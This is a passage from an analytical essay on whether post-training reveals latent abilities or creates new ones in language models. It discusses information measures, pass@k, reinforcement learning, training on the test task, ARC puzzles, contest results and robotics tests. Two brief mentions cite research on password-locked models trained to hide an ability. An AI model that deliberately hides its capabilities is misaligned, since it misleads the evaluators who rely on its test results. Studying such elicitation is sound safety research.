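| B after 4 examples | 15.8 | 15.2 | 0.6 | 0.15 |
| B after 1,000 | 2,500 | 500 | 2,000 | 2 |
| B after 10,000 | 7,000 | 5,000 | 2,000 | 0.2 |

After 1,000 examples, the two models do equally well on new questions, but A has absorbed 4 bits of information and B has absorbed 2,000. EDL also distinguishes a model that already had the ability from one that learns fast, which the number of examples can't do. A fast learner absorbs a lot of information from a few examples, while a model that already had the ability absorbs little however many it sees.

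The last column has the pattern that Donoway and colleagues predict. EDL per example falls from the start when training reveals an ability, because the first few examples produce nearly all the improvement. It may rise before it falls when training teaches an ability.

One of the paper's toy models explains the rise. Suppose the task is to translate *K* made-up words, each example shows one of them at random, and the model knows a word once it has seen it. Knowing a word saves Δ bits whenever it comes up. Then

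EDL per example ≈ (*K*Δ/*n*) · [1 − (1 + *n*/*K*) · e^(−*n*/*K*)].

With 100 words and 4 bits saved on each, EDL per example is about 0.19 bits after 10 examples. The finished model has learned only about a tenth of the words, so it is hardly better at new questions than when it started, and little of what Alice sent counts as useful. EDL per example peaks at about 1.19 bits after 179 examples, which cover roughly 83 of the words. By 1,000 examples it has fallen to 0.40 bits, because nearly every example repeats a word the model has already learned.

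A model that only has to select among abilities it already has needs far less information. Choosing among eight equally likely methods takes 3 bits, and one worked example may be enough. Donoway and colleagues claim that a label can, on average, provide more information about the underlying rule than the label contains, which is mathematically impossible. But the answers in most language tasks are long enough to carry 3 bits easily.

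### Experiments with very little information

Donoway and colleagues also summarise experiments from a companion paper, on models with 1 to 14 billion weights. In the most useful of these, the researchers controlled whether the model had the relevant skill by first teaching it something the target task required, such as multiplication written with operator symbols. Training on the target task then fitted the pattern for revealing an ability instead of the pattern for teaching one, and the information required fell by a factor of about 10 to 100. *Bits That Count*, which uses the same measure, reports that when a model already has an ability, a few bits in a single example are often enough to unlock much of its best performance.

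*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* limits the information differently, by training only a small number of randomly chosen weights. Training 10 to 100 weights closed up to 50% of the performance gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95%. If the original model scored 20% and the fully fine-tuned one 80%, for example, the first would mean a score of up to 50% and the second a score of 77%. Across different tasks, model sizes and model families, the share of the gap closed fitted an S-shaped (logistic) curve as the number of trained weights increased.

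At 32 bits each, 100 weights can hold at most 400 bytes, about the length of a few sentences. That is enough for an instruction but not for a school subject, so where so few weights closed half the gap, most of the ability must already have been in the model. The 95% figure is weaker evidence, because 10,000 weights can hold 40,000 bytes, about the length of a long chapter.

Two other results point the same way. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, lists work by one of its alumni on a rank-1 adapter, about the smallest version of a common add-on for fine-tuning. With it, a 32-billion-weight model reached 73–90% of the reasoning performance of a full fine-tune. (This is less impressive if the figure is a share of the final score rather than of the improvement, since the original model could presumably reason to some extent.)

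Instead of training the weights in the usual way, *Neural Thickets* tries random settings near the original weights, keeps the ones that do best on a task and combines them. Variants that are good at a particular task are common near the weights of large, well-trained models and very rare near those of small or poorly trained ones. Picking the best of 1,000 random variants adds only about 10 bits of information (log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10), so if the best variant is good at a task, almost everything it needed for the task was already in the original weights.

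Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues found in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* that a few demonstrations can also be enough to restore an ability that researchers trained a model to hide.

EDL can still mislead in several ways. If a model has to write "The answer is 12" instead of "12", learning the format greatly reduces the bits needed to encode the labels early in training, which can look like a revealed ability. Donoway and colleagues recommend counting only the part of the output that contains the answer. Rare skills also have little effect on EDL. A rule that saves 4 bits but applies to 1% of questions saves an average of only 0.04 bits per question, even if the rule is entirely new to the model. EDL depends on the training method too, including how much each example changes the weights, so comparisons between models are valid only if the method stays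 the same.

A low EDL doesn't strictly prove that the model had the ability, either. Suppose a developer invents a new rule, such as answering every question with its third word, and the model learns it from one example. The rule can't have been in the model before training, although the skills needed to follow it were. It seems better to treat EDL as a measure of how much training added, with "revealed" at the low end of the scale and "created" at the high end.

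### Whether the original model succeeds now and then

Donoway and colleagues' analysis covers only fine-tuning on examples. Much of the dispute about reasoning models concerns reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming problems, where a program checks the answers. The model gets no labels to copy, so researchers have mostly used another test, in which they give the original model many attempts at each problem.

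The measure is pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*,

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

A model that succeeds on 1% of attempts has a pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 attempts succeeds, of 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 92%. Testers estimate pass@*k* from *n* attempts, *c* of them correct, as 1 − C(*n*−*c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*), where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. If the original model's pass@256 is high, training that makes it succeed on the first attempt may only have made an existing solution more likely.

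Guessing can make this measure meaningless. On a question with four options, random guessing gives a pass@16 of 1 − 0.75¹⁶, or about 99%. Even on the AIME, an American mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, 1,024 random guesses would include the right answer about 64% of the time.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used pass@*k* to compare models before and after reinforcement learning, on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but with dozens or hundreds of attempts the originals caught up and usually overtook them. For example, these are the results for a 7-billion-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B, on competition mathematics problems that were not in its training set:

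| | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| After 150 training steps | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| After 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| After 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The training nearly tripled the model's first-attempt score but slightly narrowed the range of problems it could ever solve. The original model solved 23 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME at least once. A trained version solved 19, all among those 23. Another trained model solved 20 of about 50 programming problems, and its original version had solved 19 of those 20.

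Yue and colleagues checked whether the original model was reaching correct answers by guessing. A program is nearly impossible to get right by luck because it has to pass a set of tests, and the programming results showed the same pattern as the mathematics. They also read the original model's reasoning on the hardest grade-school problems it answered correctly, and found at least one sound solution for 24 out of 25. On the hardest AIME problems, they found one for five out of six, leaving out one unclear case. Their claim that the original model would readily have written the trained model's solutions is less secure, because they checked it on only two problems.

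In one study, researchers concluded that current reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already reach, but doesn't add new ones. They found that distillation, in which a model trains on solutions written by a stronger model, did add new solutions. The one distilled model they tested solved more problems than the original model at every number of attempts allowed.

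The way reinforcement learning works gives some reason to expect this. A common method has the model attempt a problem several times and scores each attempt against the group:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − *r̄*) / (σ + ε),

where *r*ᵢ is 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one, *r̄* is the group's average, σ is its standard deviation, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training makes attempts with a positive *A*ᵢ more likely. If every attempt fails, every *A*ᵢ is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, as *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) also explains. With eight attempts and a 1% success rate, that happens 92% of the time. If the model succeeds once in a million attempts, it happens practically every time.

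### Later evidence for new abilities

A developer can get past this obstacle by giving partial credit. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) looks at programming tasks that the original model failed on every attempt. Rewarding only complete solutions didn't work, so the researchers rewarded programs for the share of tests they passed. For about 450 training steps the model still solved fewer than 1% of the tasks completely, but it was passing more of the tests. After the researchers switched to rewarding complete solutions, it learned to solve nearly all of the tasks. This is the strongest of the results in favour of new abilities, because the model had no teacher's solutions to copy.

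*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) found a similar effect in a smaller model. Rewarding each step raised the frequency of a rare behaviour from about 0.5% to nearly 50%, while rewarding only the finished behaviour failed. The paper presents this as a challenge to the idea that reinforcement learning only selects from what a model can already do. But a behaviour with a 0.5% chance per attempt has about a 72% chance of appearing at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256), so by Yue and colleagues' test the original model could already produce it.

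Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, combined reinforcement learning with a small amount of teaching. In each of three rounds, the model attempted every problem 256 times to find the limit of what it could solve. The researchers then fine-tuned it on a teacher's solutions to 20 problems near that limit, and finished with ordinary reinforcement learning. Across five models, pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points. With reinforcement learning alone it fell by 0.5 points, which supports Yue and colleagues. The models trained with teaching solved 226 of the 538 test problems that the original models had never solved, but failed on 38 that the originals had solved, leaving 350 unsolved.

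The test setup may explain part of these gains. One of the five models, which had already been trained to reason by distillation, solved only 15.2% of a standard set of mathematics problems on the first attempt, while an older general-purpose model solved 49.8%. Something other than mathematical ability, perhaps a limit on answer length, probably held the reasoning model back. On the same problems, ordinary reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B's first-attempt score only from 17.7% to 24.0%, whereas Yue and colleagues raised it from 34.5% to 74.4%. Some of the 226 problems may have become solvable because the models learned to finish their answers in an acceptable form.

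Even if the whole gain is real, it doesn't contradict Yue and colleagues, who already accepted that a teacher's solutions can extend what a model can do. But Cai and colleagues also cite work more favourable to reinforcement learning on its own, such as the 2025 paper *ProRL*. *ProRL* reports that longer and more carefully controlled training can let a model solve problems it couldn't solve before.

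Rewards for final answers seem mostly to make a model more reliable at problems it can already sometimes solve, at least in short training runs, while partial credit or a teacher's examples can help it solve problems it couldn't solve before. The models in these comparisons had at most 32 billion weights, and leading companies train much larger ones for much longer, so the result for final-answer rewards may not hold for those models.

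### Accessible behaviours

Li and Liu think the argument over reinforcement learning is partly about the wrong distinction. They would instead ask whether training makes behaviours the model could already produce more likely, or extends the set of behaviours it can produce in practice, which they call its accessible support. By their definition, training elicits an ability when it works within this set and creates one when it enlarges the set.

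They derive the distinction from a formula that covers many kinds of post-training. Developers often reward good answers while penalising the model for moving too far from the original. If *p*₀(*y*) is the original probability of answer *y*, *R*(*y*) is its reward and β is the strength of the penalty, the best possible result is

*q*(*y*) ∝ *p*₀(*y*) · e^(*R*(*y*)/β).

The paper calls this a free-energy perspective because physicists use an expression of the same form. Training multiplies the original probabilities, so it can't raise the probability of an answer that started at zero, and it can do little to raise one that started close to zero.

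The multiplication can still be large. Suppose the original model gives the correct answer 1% of the time, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. With β = 0.5, the best result is a 7% success rate. With β = 0.2 it is 60%, and with β = 0.1 it is 99.6%. The model could already produce the answer before this training, even though a jump from 1% to 99.6% looks like a new ability. If the original probability had been one in a trillion, even β = 0.1 would raise it only to about one in 45 million.

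Some behaviours are out of reach because they require a series of unlikely steps. Suppose a proof has ten steps and the model gets each one right 10% of the time. A complete attempt succeeds once in 10 billion, so no realistic number of attempts would find the proof. If a program can check each step, the model can retry each one until it is right before moving on, which takes about 100 single-step attempts in total. Li and Liu count training that relies on such a process as creating an ability, because it yields complete solutions that ordinary attempts would never have produced. Their view would presumably cover the partial credit in *RL Grokking Recipe*. Someone could reply that the model could already do every step. The disagreement is about whether the ability in question is doing a step or completing the proof, and no measurement can decide that.

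By this account, the type of training doesn't show whether an ability is new. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions can extend what a model can do, while reinforcement learning may only increase how often the model produces solutions it could already reach. Li and Liu point out that comparisons between the two methods are often unfair. If reinforcement learning uses a program to pick out correct attempts, a fair comparison would use fine-tuning on attempts picked out by the same program.

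Whether training reveals an ability or creates one depends on how many attempts count as practical, since almost any behaviour would appear with unlimited attempts. A behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 attempts has less than a 10% chance of appearing in 100, but is almost certain to appear in 10,000. Training that makes this behaviour reliable therefore creates an ability if the budget is 100 attempts, but reveals one if it is 10,000. Similarly, a problem that a model solves on 0.3% of attempts has about a 46% chance of going unsolved in 256, so some of the problems that Cai and colleagues count as newly solvable may have been solvable before training.

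Li and Liu accept this dependence, and describe accessible support as a diagnostic aid with no single correct way to measure it. It can be used to reach a clear answer only after someone has chosen the budget, and the same is true of the budget reply to the objection that every ability is latent.

### Where the tests disagree

The amount of information a model needs from further training and the number of times it succeeds can give opposite answers about whether it already has an ability. A model trained to hide an ability may fail in all of 256 attempts, which suggests that it lacks the ability, even though a few demonstrations would restore it. A model that guesses among four options is almost sure to succeed at least once in 16 attempts, but it might have to absorb thousands of bits to learn the subject. The amount of information is the better guide in both cases.

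Nobody has properly worked out the information test for the dispute over reinforcement learning, though. Picking out an answer that a model gives 1% of the time takes about 6.6 bits (log₂ 100). If reinforcement learning had to do this separately for 1,000 unrelated problems, it would supply about 6,600 bits. But a few bits might be enough if one general change, such as checking its own work, made the model reliable on all 1,000. Yue and colleagues' results are consistent with either case, because they show that the original model could reach each solution but not how much information was needed to make it do so reliably.

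It is also unclear whether becoming reliable counts as gaining an ability. If a capability has to be reliable, a model that solves 10% of problems on the first attempt and 69% within 256 attempts can be credited with the higher figure only if there is a way to pick out the correct attempts. Tests can often do this for programs. There may be no equivalent for an essay or a business plan, in which case training that makes the good attempt come first gives the model something it lacked.

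Cai and colleagues' method would be a good case for comparing the tests because it includes fine-tuning on about 60 worked solutions, and EDL already applies to fine-tuning. If the models absorbed only a few bits from those solutions, the newly solvable problems were probably close to what the models could already do. If they absorbed thousands, the teacher probably supplied much of the ability. The reinforcement learning that followed would still need a separate measure.

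## Does training for one kind of task carry over to others?

Special training counts against a claim of generality if it improves only the task it targets, but not if it also improves other tasks, even if the ability it creates is completely new. Suppose that after training on a million chess games, a model also gets better at draughts, at scheduling deliveries and at spotting mistakes in its own arguments. Its chess score is then evidence of a wider improvement, although the developer was only trying to improve its chess. If the model improves only at chess, the score is evidence about chess alone.

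A narrow gain doesn't make a model less general unless the training damaged something else, but it does make the new score a poor guide to what else the model can do. Training is also more likely to carry over to tasks similar to those it covered. Training on chess games will almost certainly help with chess positions the model has never seen and may help with other board games, but it is very unlikely to help with tax law. A developer who reports that training carried over to unseen problems may mean only new problems of the same kind.

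### Practice at multiple choice

Copying a test's questions into the training data is cheating, but developers can use their knowledge of a test in other ways without breaking any rule. If they know that an important test is multiple-choice, they can add many other multiple-choice questions to the training data. They can also choose the mixture of training data that gives the best test scores. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) calls all such practices "training on the test task".

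They compared 56 models, with 70 million to 70 billion weights, on two popular tests. MMLU asks multiple-choice questions about many subjects, and GSM8K consists of mathematical problems that take several steps. They divided the models into those trained before November 2023 and those trained after, because developers' reports began to mention this kind of preparation at about that time. Then they fitted the formula

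*A* = α · max(0, log *C* − *c*) + θ*N* + *r*

where *A* is a model's score, *C* is the computation used in its pre-training, *c* is the point below which models only guess, and *r* is the score from guessing. *N* is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so θ is the average advantage of being newer, for the same amount of computation. It came to about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

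The newer models might have been better in general, or they might have had more practice at this kind of test. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues couldn't check, because most developers had not published their training data, so they gave all the models the same practice. They trained every model on about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests before testing it on MMLU, and on about 600,000 mathematics problems before testing it on GSM8K. The newer models' advantage fell to half a point on each test, too little to distinguish from zero. The older models had gained much more from the practice, and some went from scoring at chance to scoring far above it.

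They also produced this effect deliberately. Fine-tuning some of the older models on the practice questions put them 8.6 points ahead of the originals on MMLU and 22.3 points ahead on GSM8K. After further practice for both groups, the lead shrank to 0.6 points on each.

A third experiment varied the format of the questions. ARC Challenge (unrelated to ARC Prize) consists of grade-school questions, and HellaSwag tests common sense. Testers usually present the questions without listing the options, and count as the model's answer the option to which it assigns the highest probability as a continuation. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues ran both tests this way and as multiple choice.

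| Test and format | Newer models' lead, in points | Lead after equal practice |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge, options not listed | 0.1 | |
| ARC Challenge, multiple choice | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag, options not listed | 1.2 | |
| HellaSwag, multiple choice | 11.4 | 0.9 |

The newer models' lead on MMLU also nearly disappeared when the questions were presented without answer options. Apparently, the newer models were better at answering multiple-choice questions but didn't know more than the older ones.

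Training for one multiple-choice test also helped with multiple-choice tests on other subjects, so the skill did carry over, although this is usually taken as a case of narrow gains. The training didn't help with the same questions in another format, and readers of an MMLU score are interested in the subjects rather than the format.

After all the models had the same practice, those with more pre-training still did better, and the formula explained 99% of the variation in MMLU scores and 96% in GSM8K scores. Differences in special preparation had hidden a fairly simple relationship between computation and skill.

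Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues recommend equal practice as a general remedy because they think nobody can detect or prevent training on the test task. They compare it to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at high altitude had an advantage. The organisers let everyone train at altitude instead of banning it. Equal practice makes comparisons fairer, but it measures what models can do after preparation. It is little guide to how they would handle a task nobody had prepared them for, which is what matters on the first view of generality. It also requires access to the weights, or at least a way to fine-tune the model, which the companies with the best models don't always offer.

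### ARC puzzles in the training data

The effect of special practice on OpenAI's o3 is hard to separate from that of the rest of its training. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), an early version scored 75.7% on 100 unpublished ARC-AGI-1 puzzles with 6 samples per puzzle, and 87.5% with 1,024. GPT-4o had scored 5% that year. OpenAI said it had trained this version of o3 on 75% of the public training set, about 300 puzzles. The rules allowed this, since ARC Prize publishes that set for training. But ARC Prize hadn't tested a version without this training, so it couldn't say how much the training had helped.

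The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 is an imperfect comparison because it differed from the earlier version in more than its training on the puzzles. OpenAI said that it had not trained the released model directly on them, though ARC Prize thought the model had probably been exposed to some indirectly, because they were publicly available. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) gives its scores as 41% at the low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. The released model could also read images and had less computation available for each answer, and OpenAI had fine-tuned it for chat. Any of these differences could explain part of the gap between 53% and the earlier version's 75.7%.

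The comparison gives a rough limit on how much direct practice helped. If the other changes didn't improve the released version's score, the early version would have scored at least 53% without direct practice. Practice would then account for at most 23 of the 71 points by which the early version beat GPT-4o, or about a third. Most of the improvement probably came from something else, possibly including indirect exposure to the puzzles.

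The released o3 scored below 3% on ARC-AGI-2, which has the same format as ARC-AGI-1 but harder puzzles. So its skill didn't carry over far, but that doesn't necessarily mean its success on ARC-AGI-1 came from training for that test, since the harder puzzles could also explain the lower score.

Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think shows a more direct sign of having been trained on ARC material. *ARC Prize 2025* reports that the model was given only grids of digits but used the puzzles' colour codes unprompted, calling 3 green and 6 magenta in its reasoning. Knowing these codes doesn't help solve a puzzle, though, and ARC Prize could not work out how much the ARC material had helped.

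Developers could easily get more practice material. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) lists several programs that generate new ARC-style puzzles, including one that can make new versions of all 400 public training puzzles.

Testers who don't know what a model trained on can check whether it can use a puzzle's rule for tasks other than solving the puzzle. In *PotARCin* (2026), models had to define the rule, classify, generate and edit examples of it, and apply it in reverse. Claude Opus 4.6, at a low reasoning setting, solved 87.6% of the ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles in the normal way, but got all five of the other exercises right for only 37.6%. This drop overstates the model's weakness, because passing five exercises is harder than passing one. If its successes on the five exercises were unrelated, we would expect it to pass all five for only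 30.2% of the puzzles, based on its score on each.

Another model, Kimi K2.5, solved only 63.4% of the puzzles in the normal way, 24 points behind Opus, but passed all five other exercises for 38.6% of them. Opus's lead disappeared when the models had to use the same rules differently, much as the newer models' lead on MMLU disappeared when the format changed.

### What a tiny specialist's score shows

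A system can do fairly well on ARC puzzles without being able to do anything else. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a model with 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2 in the 2026 competition. The winner of the 2025 competition scored 24%, and the released version of o3, which could write software and discuss contract law, scored less than 3%.

Other small systems had already done surprisingly well. The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which improves its answer over repeated rounds, has only 7 million weights. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) describes a modified version that does slightly better. CompressARC trains a new network with 76,000 weights for every puzzle, using only that puzzle's examples. Vakde trained a small network from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card (*44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*). The network trained on the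 examples from both the training puzzles and the test puzzles, with the test answers hidden. Case and Danger used no neural network. Their program, AlexNot, searches for the rule that describes a puzzle's examples most compactly (*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*).

| System | Weights | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | 76,000 | 20% | 4% |
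| TRM | 7 million | 45% | 8% |
| Modified TRM | About as many | 50% | 8.3% |
| Vakde's network | Small | 44% | 7% |
| AlexNot | None | | 13.3% |
| 2026 competition model | 76 million | | 35.7% |

These scores come from different sets of puzzles, some public and some not, so small differences between them mean little. But the scores show that 35% on ARC-AGI-2 is not, by itself, evidence of general ability. Vakde suggests that the puzzles suit specialists partly because every concept needed for the test puzzles also appears in the training puzzles.

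A language model can match a specialist system's score without being a specialist itself, just as a mathematician can match a pocket calculator at sums. Telling whether the model is a specialist also takes other information, including what else it can do and how it was prepared for the test.

Some of the tiny systems might even rate well by Chollet's formula, because they learn from so little data. Vakde's network learned from about a thousand puzzles, while a language model is trained on trillions of words, so the network may be the more efficient learner within this one family of puzzles. Its range is too narrow for Chollet to call it general, but a large model with a higher score hasn't necessarily learned better.

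"Trained from scratch" means only that the 76-million-weight model didn't start from a language model. It could still have practised on millions of generated puzzles. *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC* (2026) notes that small systems differ in how much they train before and during the test, and that people often overlook this when they compare scores. In its experiments, TRM did much worse if it trained only during the test, whereas VARC, with 18 million weights, remained competitive. For TRM, then, practice on some ARC puzzles carried over to others, but this is carry-over within one kind of task.

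General models have scored much higher. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports a score of 87.22 on ARC-AGI-2 with Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an openly available language model with 176 billion weights. Copies of the model wrote and tested programs to transform the grids, and another step revised their answers. The same model also did well on ARC-AGI-3, a rather different test. But Frieder built a separate procedure for each test, used reinforcement learning for some of the submissions, and credits the results to many choices together. The high score therefore doesn't show how well the model would have done without special preparation.

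### A programming specialist and its successor

The best-documented comparison between a specially prepared model and a more general one is in programming. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares three of the company's own systems. The first, o1, was a general reasoning model. OpenAI then made a specialist version, o1-ioi, for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. The third, o3, came later and had no strategies designed for contests.

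OpenAI made o1-ioi by giving o1 more reinforcement learning on hard programming problems and adding software to choose among its answers. The software divided each problem into the parts that earn separate marks and had the model write 10,000 programs for each part. It ran the programs on test inputs the model made up, grouped those that gave the same outputs, and ranked the groups. It then submitted up to 50 programs, starting with the hardest parts. OpenAI tuned the ranking on problems from earlier Olympiads.

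The paper gives ratings on Codeforces, a website for programming contests, which make it possible to see what each kind of preparation added.

| System | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 |
| o1-ioi, special training only | 1807 |
| o1-ioi, rejecting programs that fail the public tests | 2092 |
| o1-ioi, full strategy | 2214 |
| o3 | 2724 |

Specialising o1 raised its rating by 541 points, 134 from training and 407 from software. Moving from o1 to o3 raised the rating by 1,051 points. By the usual rating formula, o3 would finish ahead of the specialised o1 with both the training and the software about 95% of the time.

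The Olympiad results were similar. In the live contest, the specialist o1-ioi scored 213 points, close to the middle of the human field. It would have averaged 156 by submitting 50 of its programs at random. OpenAI later gave o3 the same problems, and it scored 395.64, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. o3 wrote about 1,000 programs per problem, and OpenAI submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation. During training, o3 had learned a version of o1-ioi's checking procedure, often writing a second program that was slow but simple and comparing the two programs' outputs.

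This is good evidence that a model can learn to handle for itself steps that engineers previously built around it, but much weaker evidence that general training beats special training. OpenAI used more reinforcement learning for o3 than for o1 but did not say how much of it was on contest problems, so o3 may have been trained on more of them than the specialist was. The version of o3 tested on the Olympiad was also later than the one tested on Codeforces and had more recent training data.

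OpenAI also tested ordinary software work, which is more relevant to whether training carries over. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, o3 scored 22.8 points higher than o1 without any special strategy. Perhaps learning to reason about contest problems helped with real ones, or perhaps OpenAI trained o3 on both. The paper doesn't discuss how o1-ioi compared with o1 on SWE-bench, which would have been more informative because OpenAI knew exactly what training it had added to o1. A higher score for o1-ioi would have shown that the contest training carried over.

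Special preparation is still common in programming, partly because it lets weaker models compete. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) reports a gold-medal score on the 2025 Olympiad with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model. The software writes many programs, groups those that behave alike, ranks them and submits them in rotation, a strategy very similar to the one o3 didn't need. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes a pipeline that also specialises the model itself, using selected problems, artificial solutions and both kinds of post-training. A gold medal therefore no longer shows whether a system is a specialist. Samadi and colleagues add that companies often claim gold-medal results without disclosing their methods.

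### From special systems to general models in mathematics

Mathematics went through a similar change. In 2024 Google DeepMind tested two specialized systems on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems. AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them, and AlphaGeometry 2 handled only geometry. People had to translate the problems into formal language first, and some solutions took days. Together they solved four of the six problems, enough for a silver medal. In 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of that year's six problems with a language model that read the problems and wrote its proofs in English, within the contest's time limit.

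Google DeepMind said it had given its version of Gemini a collection of good solutions to math problems, along with some general hints about Olympiad questions. OpenAI described its methods as general-purpose but did not publish its training data. The change from 2024 to 2025 therefore shows that a special kind of system was no longer necessary, but it is unclear how much special training was still needed.

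*ARC Prize 2025* credits reasoning systems with the Olympiad gold, a perfect score at that year's main university programming contest, and the progress on ARC-AGI-2. It considers their range of tasks much broader than that of earlier language models but still fairly narrow.

In 2026 AI solved famous open problems. Faisal mentions two that ARC Prize highlighted: OpenAI's proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. ARC Prize thinks these proofs draw on the same abilities as its puzzle games, namely working out the goal, planning, remembering and exploring.

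If ARC Prize is right, abilities are carrying over between very different tasks. But the results would look the same if the companies had trained their models separately for mathematics and for games. Claude is a general model that people also use for software and office work, and Alpöge didn't need a separate system like AlphaProof. This shows that the model is broad, but not that training in one area helped in another, because a company could in principle get the same breadth from many separate training programmes. The proofs establish carry-over only from the mathematics in the training data to new mathematics.

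### Language models in control of a robot

Moving a robot is much further from what language models usually do. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which each model controls a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The model works in a coding harness and has ten tasks, such as adding a number on an abacus, watering plants and delivering checkmate on a chessboard. It gets five practice episodes for each task, from which it may keep only the notes and code it writes. It then attempts each task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

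GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Astra succeeded every time at using the abacus, playing a given tune on a toy piano, and fitting a part onto a cart that arrives on a conveyor. All the models walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode. But they got only five dishes into the dishwasher in 90 combined attempts, and no model ended an attempt with any laundry in the washing machine.

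The practice is special preparation, but it doesn't count against generality the way such preparation usually does, because every model gets the same small amount and has to turn it into something useful itself. The new scenes then test whether the notes and code work outside the rooms where the model practised. This is close to what Chollet wanted to measure.

How much the models contribute to the walking depends on what the software between model and robot does. In experiments earlier in 2026, Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they had to move the joints themselves, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller that engineers had already trained. Anthropic concluded that leading models could not yet control a humanoid without such a controller. If the walking comes from one, the perfect record in navigation shows only that the models can steer the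 robot.

General models have also overtaken specialist models in robotics. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks systems on a combination of many robot tests, and language models hold the top two places, ahead of every system designed to control robots. Playground also tracks the share of tasks that the best system can do in at least four out of five attempts. On five tests followed since January 2025, that share was 43% in November 2026, up from 25% three months earlier and 17% a year before that.

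The history of GPT-6 Astra suggests that its skill at controlling robots carried over from other kinds of tasks. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) reports that OpenAI advertised the model for using computers, and that its demonstrations included 3D models of a house and a car's transmission. People wondered whether a model with such a good sense of space could control a robot. An OpenAI employee gave it a cheap robot arm and some brushes, and by the fifth try it had made a very good painting of the Golden Gate Bridge.

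Training on 3D modelling may well have improved the model's control of robots. But the employee worked on robotics at OpenAI, and a company with a robotics team could easily have included robot data in the training. If it did, the model's skill would come partly from direct practice. The uneven results in Artificial Analysis's test don't settle this, because a model could be good with an abacus and bad with laundry under either explanation.

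### Training in one domain and testing in others

Researchers can avoid most of this uncertainty by training one model on a known set of tasks and testing it on different ones before and after. Any undisclosed data from the original training is common to both versions, so it can't easily explain a difference between their results. It still could if the new training made it easier for the model to recall answers from that data. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues ran this kind of experiment with the older models, although the training tasks were similar to the test tasks.

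*Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) tests whether training carries over to much less similar tasks. Its training set has 1,535 tasks that a model carries out by typing commands to a computer. Its tests include similar tasks, as well as customer service for an airline and a shop, school and competition mathematics, and ciphers. To check whether the training set contained any test answers, the researchers compared all 1,535 tasks with 3,251 test questions, looking for copied passages, near-duplicates and questions with similar content.

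This check guards against copied questions, but not against the effect that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found. Training a model to type commands for hours might teach it to keep going, to check that a file exists and to finish with an answer in the required form. Those habits would improve its scores on many tests, including mathematics tests, without making it better at mathematics. Because they are worth having and carry over to other tasks, they would support a claim that the model had become more generally useful, but not that it had learned to reason better.

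A control group would help separate these effects. Suppose, with invented figures, that training on chess games raises a model's score by 55 points on chess puzzles and by 11, a fifth as much, on a set of other board games. If the same amount of training on crosswords raises the board-game score by 9 points, only 2 of the 11 are due to anything specific to chess. The other 9 probably come from something that both kinds of training teach, such as following instructions or answering in the right format.

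## Does a harness supply memory or supply the solution? The record of ARC-AGI-3

A harness can change a model's score as much as training does. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in one harness and 99.9% in another. The higher score is the better guide to what Astra can do if the second harness only gave it access to its own earlier reasoning. If that harness contained instructions for solving the games, much of the credit belongs to whoever wrote the harness.

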